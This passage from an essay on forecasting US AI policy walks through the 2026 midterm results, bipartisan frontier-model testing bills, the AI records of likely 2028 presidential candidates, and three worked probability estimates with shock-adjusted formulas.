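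3. Adjust for who can block the action, which means asking what each of those people wants as well as counting them.
4. Set aside some probability for a shock, and estimate separately what would happen after one.

The last step combines two estimates, where *s* is the chance of a shock:

P = (1 − s) × P(if no shock) + s × P(if shock)

Suppose a forecaster in late 2024 had estimated the chance that every American company would stay free to release its AI models until the end of 2026. She might have put it at 95 percent if nothing alarming happened and 40 percent if something did, with a 30 percent chance of something alarming. Her overall forecast should then have been 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 40, or about 79 percent. That is still a confident forecast, but in June 2026 it would have looked much less mistaken than 95 percent.

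There is little evidence for choosing *s*. In the 25 months between the 2024 election and December 2026, one event, the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, clearly changed federal policy on the most capable models. If such events come at random about once every 25 months, the chance of at least one before the next inauguration, also about 25 months away, is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. A rate estimated from one event could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

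The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

### Where things stand in December 2026

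Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and take control in January. They will have at least 260 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 seats in the Senate, counting the two independents who caucus with them. Trump remains president until January 20, 2029, so government will be divided for the next two years. He can't run again in the November 7, 2028 election.

Commentators disagree about how much AI influenced the midterms. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who thinks anger at the administration's closeness to the AI industry was a powerful theme, though less important than prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, denies that it was "the AI election" and thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and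 ballot measures.

In those ballot measures, voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42 percent of registered voters considered limits on building data centres very important or their most important issue (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). A Democratic House candidate drew cheers at a New York rally for promising to ban data centres and did not mention the wider risks of AI (Colvin 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Members of Congress tend to sponsor bills on the issues they campaigned on, so the election is better evidence that the new Congress will work on data centres than that it will make companies submit their models for testing.

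The new majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's approval, and the law firm WilmerHale expects a lot of both. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the firm predicts that Democrats will examine how the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to China. It also expects questions about the government's AI testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

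To pass most bills, Democrats would need 60 votes in the Senate, including four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and 28 to 30 Republican representatives.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it because the defeat could discredit the advisers who steered him, and because AI companies have been softening their opposition. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the libertarian Cato Institute, also assumes that a law would need Trump's signature, but expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light rules.

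Trump's statements support Londono's view. When AI executives asked for more oversight in September, he called the warnings a "HOAX" and described himself as the only guardrail AI needed. Newton also cites the discouraging precedent of social media, which Congress argued about for years after the 2016 election without passing meaningful rules.

### Bills with support in both parties

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills before Congress in September 2026. A few have sponsors from both parties, and these bills differ on who would do the testing.

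Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced the strictest bill in September 2025, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, co-sponsored it. It would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI systems, and developers would have to take part. When Trump signed his voluntary scheme in June 2026, Hawley welcomed it but said he would go further and make reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

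In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a broad draft AI bill. It would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. This provision might matter more for continuity than the rest of the draft, because a president can abolish a programme that exists only by executive decision much more easily than one in a statute.

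In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and set stricter requirements for larger companies. They would have to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a larger package called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

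The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the government test AI models, while the FRONTIER Act, according to its sponsors' summary, would have companies pay outsiders to check them. A forecast that Congress will "require testing" could therefore be judged right or wrong about the same law, depending on which kind of testing the forecaster meant.

Support in both parties has not yet produced a law. Senators from both parties spent part of 2026 negotiating a safety bill, but by late September the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether they could introduce one before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). All of these bills expire with the current Congress in early January, and any sponsors who remain will have to reintroduce them. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't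 wait until 2028 to act. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

### What the likely candidates have done about AI

No governor had declared a 2028 presidential run by early December. *A little taste of 2028* (Miller, 2026) reports that several Democrats considering a run met at a governors' conference that month, including JB Pritzker of Illinois, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, Wes Moore of Maryland and Andy Beshear of Kentucky. Gavin Newsom of California did not attend, but *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) calls him a presumptive candidate. The most relevant Republican governor here is Ron DeSantis of Florida.

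Newsom has by far the longest record on AI. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost and might miss dangerous smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. On September 9, 2026, a day after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew enormous attention, he signed two more bills, on independent assessments and audits of AI models (Beeton 2026, *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*). Nine days later he issued an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight and "kill switches".

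The bill he vetoed in 2024 included shutdown switches, so a forecaster who relied on that veto would have been misled. His later actions are probably a better guide. He issued the order on his own initiative, while the legislature sent him the bills, and governors' own initiatives have generally carried over to the presidency better than laws they only signed. He also boasts that the laws are the first of their kind in the country, as politicians do with a signature cause before an election.

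The other Democratic governors have done less about frontier models:

- **Pritzker** signed a law in 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy. In September 2026 he published a list of demands for the industry and Washington.
- **Shapiro** issued an order on how Pennsylvania's government uses generative AI. In a speech the same month he called for federal rules with independent oversight by third parties, and conceded that a state can do little about a global technology.
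- **Moore and Beshear** have mostly dealt with their own governments' use of AI, Moore through an executive order in 2024 and Beshear by signing a law in 2025.

DeSantis broke with the White House on state AI laws. Shortly before Trump signed the December 2025 order, DeSantis wrote that an executive order can't preempt state legislation. He asked Florida's legislature for a state AI law with parental controls on chatbots and a right for local governments to refuse data centres. How I Vote's *2028 Field Updates* (2026), a voters' guide, still covers him as a possible candidate.

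The governors' records may not matter. Griffiths (2026), in *5 Potential 2028 Presidential Candidates Who Could Jump Into the Race*, sees no clear front-runner in either party, and in a national poll from late November, neither party's leading contender was a governor. Former vice president Kamala Harris led Newsom by 14 points among Democrats, and Vice President JD Vance led Secretary of State Marco Rubio by 9 points among Republicans.

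Harris served in the government that wrote the 2023 AI order, and she announced the AI Safety Institute herself. Vance's statements have been consistent, according to Stokel-Walker. In Paris in February 2025 he warned European leaders against burdensome rules, and in September 2026 he said AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse", because he suspects large firms of wanting rules that shut out smaller ones. But he belongs to the administration that made Anthropic withdraw two models. His speeches suggest he would not ask Congress for a licensing law, but they are a poor guide to what he would do if a model frightened security officials.

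Other Democrats have gone further than the governors. Representative Ro Khanna wants a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing models without certification. Former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg wants regulation like that for nuclear power or aviation, and Senator Jon Ossoff says a capable president would rush inspectors into the leading laboratories. They took little political risk in saying so, because the public was alarmed and nobody could hold them to it yet. Still, when nearly all the likely nominees lean the same way, a forecaster can predict the nominee's general position without knowing who will win.

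### Three illustrations

The following forecasts illustrate the method. Most of the inputs are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. Each range comes from repeating the calculation with the least and most favourable inputs that seem plausible.

**Would a Democratic president revoke the December 2025 order on state AI laws by April 30, 2029, within 100 days of taking office?**

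The long-run revocation rate is too low to predict what presidents will do if they behave like recent ones. An estimate of 45 percent falls between Biden's rate of 30 percent in about 100 days and Trump's rate of 64 percent in a year.

A pledge would raise it a lot. The order threatens laws that Democratic states have passed, including some that Newsom signed, so it seems more likely than not that the nominee would promise to revoke it. Suppose the chance of a specific pledge is 60 percent. Trump kept his pledge about Biden's AI order within hours, which suggests about 90 percent if there is a pledge. Without one, the estimate stays at 45:

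0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 45 = 54 + 18 = 72 percent

Nobody can block a revocation, so the third step changes nothing. The main risk is that the order no longer matters by 2029, because a court has struck it down or Congress has passed a national law that overrides state ones. With a 15 percent chance of that, and a 30 percent chance that the president would formally revoke the order anyway:

0.85 × 72 + 0.15 × 30 = 61.2 + 4.5 = about 66 percent

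The estimated chance of revocation ranges from roughly 45 to 85 percent. It is uncertain partly because Biden left Trump's two first-term AI orders in force, though those orders did not threaten anybody. Democrats might also come to favor preemption once they could write the national rules themselves, and Trahan has already put her name to a draft that includes it. The Justice Department is more likely to stop challenging state AI laws in court, because a new attorney general could drop the cases without any revocation.

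**Will a federal agency still be testing new models from at least two American developers on January 20, 2030, whichever party wins?**

At the usual rate for young programmes, 86 to 88 percent would go three years without ending or changing substantially. The chance that the testing centre will still be testing models is higher, because it could change substantially and still test them. The centre has also already continued through one change of party and two changes of name.

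Democrats want more testing, so 95 percent seems fair if they win. Under a Republican it might be 88 percent. Trump's administration expanded the testing, but it could lapse if a successor lost interest or fell out with the companies, which take part voluntarily. If the chance of a Democratic president is 60 percent, the estimate is:

0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 88 = 57 + 35.2 = about 92 percent

The 60 percent chance of a Democratic president is a guess from early polls and the midterms, and midterms are a weak guide. Republicans won the House by large margins in 1994 and 2010, and both times the Democratic president won re-election two years later. The guess has little effect on the result, which would be 91 percent if the chance were 40 percent and 93 percent if it were 70 percent.

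A shock would more often strengthen testing than end it, but a serious quarrel between the government and the companies could stop it. If we assume a 5 percent chance of something like that, and an even chance that testing would survive it, the probability that testing continues is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 50, or about 90 percent, with a range of 77 to 97.

**Would Congress pass a law requiring federal testing of frontier models in the next president's first year?**

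No such law exists now, and the tendency of policy to continue makes one less likely to pass. Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce. A president's priorities pass more often, but they can take most of the first year or longer. George W. Bush's school law took 353 days despite wide support in both parties, and Barack Obama's health law took 14 months.

Suppose a Democratic president had pledged the law and had a Democratic Congress. The chance that they would finish a bill in a year might be 40 percent if a simple majority were enough. They would also need some Republican senators, and since Hawley and Blackburn have backed mandatory testing already, the chance of finding enough might be 75 percent. That gives 0.40 × 75, or 30 percent. Under a Republican president the figure might be 10. With the same 60 percent chance of a Democrat:

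0.60 × 30 + 0.40 × 10 = 18 + 4 = 22 percent

An AI disaster could change this quickly. If there is a 20 percent chance of one serious enough to move Congress, and a 50 percent chance that a law would follow within the year, the estimate becomes 0.80 × 22 + 0.20 × 50, or about 28 percent. The range is wide, from 10 to 46 percent.

All this assumes that Congress hasn't already passed such a law, as Hashim expects it to in 2027. For that to happen before the next inauguration, the House must pass a testing bill, the Senate must find 60 votes for it, and either Trump must sign it or Congress must override his veto. If the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 85, 50 and 35 percent, the chance of all three is 15 percent. Hashim could fairly answer that a bill with 60 Senate votes would put pressure on Trump. Raising the chances to 90, 60 and 60 percent gives 32 percent. He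 and Londono disagree mostly about the chance of a signature or an override.

Combining the two periods gives a roughly 39 percent chance (15 + 0.85 × 28) that such a law exists by January 2030. The chance would be considerably higher if the definition also accepted private audits, as in the FRONTIER Act.

### Does AI move too fast for such forecasts?

A sceptic could say that it is pointless to forecast in 2026 what AI policy will be in 2029, because models improve so much between elections that politicians will face different problems. Recent history supports this. Forecasts from November 2024 did well for a year and then missed the government's controls on new models. Positions can also change within days. Beeton cites a count of at least 22 elected officials, nearly all Democrats, who responded to the Anthropic researcher's warning by calling for legislation within about a day.

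But rapid change in AI affects politicians' goals much more than their powers. In 2029 a president will still be able to revoke an executive order alone, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate unless senators change the rules. The objection therefore affects the three forecasts differently.

Faster change slightly weakens the forecast about the state-law order, because a new law or dispute is more likely to have overtaken the order by 2029. Doubling the chance of that to 30 percent lowers the estimate from 66 to 59 percent.

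Faster progress gives both parties more reason to keep testing models, so the 90 percent forecast can stand. The content of the tests is much less certain. Trump's June order had the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency develop hacking benchmarks for deciding which models the order covers. By 2030 the main worry could be biological weapons, or systems that companies use internally and never release, which a test before release would miss. Another agency could also be doing the testing, so the forecast question does not name one.

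The forecast about a testing law is the most sensitive to a disaster, but the effect is modest. Doubling the chance of a disaster that moves Congress, from 20 to 40 percent, raises the estimate from 28 to 33 percent. After Mythos, the president signed an order within two months, while Congress had still passed no testing law by December. Evidence that Congress had learned to act quickly would raise the estimate more. Forecasters will get some evidence on this in the first half of 2027, from whether the new majorities bring a testing bill to a vote.
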